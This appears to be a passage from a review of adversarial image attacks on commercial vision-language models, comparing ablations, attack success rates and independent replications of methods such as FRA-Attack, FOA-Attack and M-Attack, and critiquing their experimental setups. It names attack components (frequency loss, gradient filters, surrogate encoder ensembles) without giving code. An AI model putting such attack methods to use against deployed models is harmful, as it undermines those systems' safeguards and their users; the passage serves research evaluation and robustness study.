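| Version | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOA-Attack | 27.3% | 51.3% | 30.9% | 36.5% |
| FRA-Attack without the frequency loss | 38.7% | 74.0% | 48.1% | 53.6% |
| FRA-Attack without the gradient filter | 39.0% | 72.7% | 53.1% | 54.9% |
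| Full FRA-Attack | 44.5% | 76.8% | 50.8% | 57.4% |

The frequency loss adds 4 points on average when the filter is already present. FRA-Attack still leads FOA-Attack by 17 points without the frequency loss and by 18 points without the filter, so neither part alone can explain the whole lead. The two parts may partly substitute for each other, or the lead may come from other details of the setup. A version without either part would distinguish these explanations, but the table doesn't include one.

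FRA-Attack's average on 100 pairs falls from 60% to 38% when its optimiser runs without momentum. The setup gives every attack 300 steps with momentum, but the appendix lists Adam as the optimiser for M-Attack-v2. The appendix also describes a three-stage random crop for FRA-Attack and M-Attack-v2, but does not specify the crops for FOA-Attack. The comparison between whole attacks therefore uses the same encoders and budget, but may not use the same crops.

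The ablations also don't show that high frequencies are the reason the loss works. Moving the cut-off from component 5 to component 20 changed the average success rate by less than a percentage point. The developers take this as a sign that the method is robust, but showing that the high components are better would require testing the low ones under the same conditions.

No loss made up for having too few surrogate encoders. With CLIP ViT-B/16 as the only surrogate, FRA-Attack succeeded 6% of the time on GPT-5.4, 23% on Claude and 14% on Gemini, while FOA-Attack succeeded 3%, 7% and 5% of the time, respectively.

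SGHA-Attack beats M-Attack by 32 points on GPT-4o with the same kind of encoder ensemble and the same budgets. The full attack adds more target images, a caption and earlier layers all at once, so the result shows that the combination helps but not which part is responsible.

### Results from other teams

M-Attack's results on recent models are among the better supported in this literature, because two teams that share no authors with the M-Attack paper ran it and obtained similar rates. The table compares their results. The second team tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, while Wang and colleagues don't specify a version.

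| Attack | Victim | Wang and colleagues | FRA-Attack's developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | GPT-5.4 | 23.0% | 23.4% |
| M-Attack | Gemini 2.5 | 44.2% | 42.9% |
| FOA-Attack | GPT-5.4 | 27.6% | 27.3% |
| FOA-Attack | Gemini 2.5 | 46.9% | 47.5% |
| M-Attack-v2 | GPT-5.4 | 36.9% | 37.9% |
| M-Attack-v2 | Gemini 2.5 | 63.0% | 65.9% |
| AdvDiffVLM | GPT-5.4 | 11.6% | 0.0% |
| AdvDiffVLM | Gemini 2.5 | 12.3% | 1.0% |

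The FRA-Attack test is the only independent test of FOA-Attack, because Xiaojun Jia, FOA-Attack's first author, also co-wrote the PRAFAttack and SGHA-Attack papers. The close agreement is still reassuring, since both teams drew their photographs from the same two collections but worded the request for a description differently.

Two teams got very different results with AdvDiffVLM, which generates altered images with a diffusion model. On Claude 4.6, Wang and colleagues measured a success rate of 30.4%, while FRA-Attack's developers measured 0% on Opus and 1% on Sonnet. The gap is too large to be chance, even though the second team used only 100 pairs. The two teams probably ran the attack with different settings. Comparing a new method with a badly configured baseline overstates the new method's improvement.

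At least one outside team has tested PRAFAttack, one of the newer attacks. Shahgir and colleagues measured a rate of 61.6%, below its developers' average of 75.1% on six closed models, but the test conditions differed, so this isn't a direct replication. The rates given here for FRA-Attack, SGHA-Attack and IAU-FOA all come from their developers.
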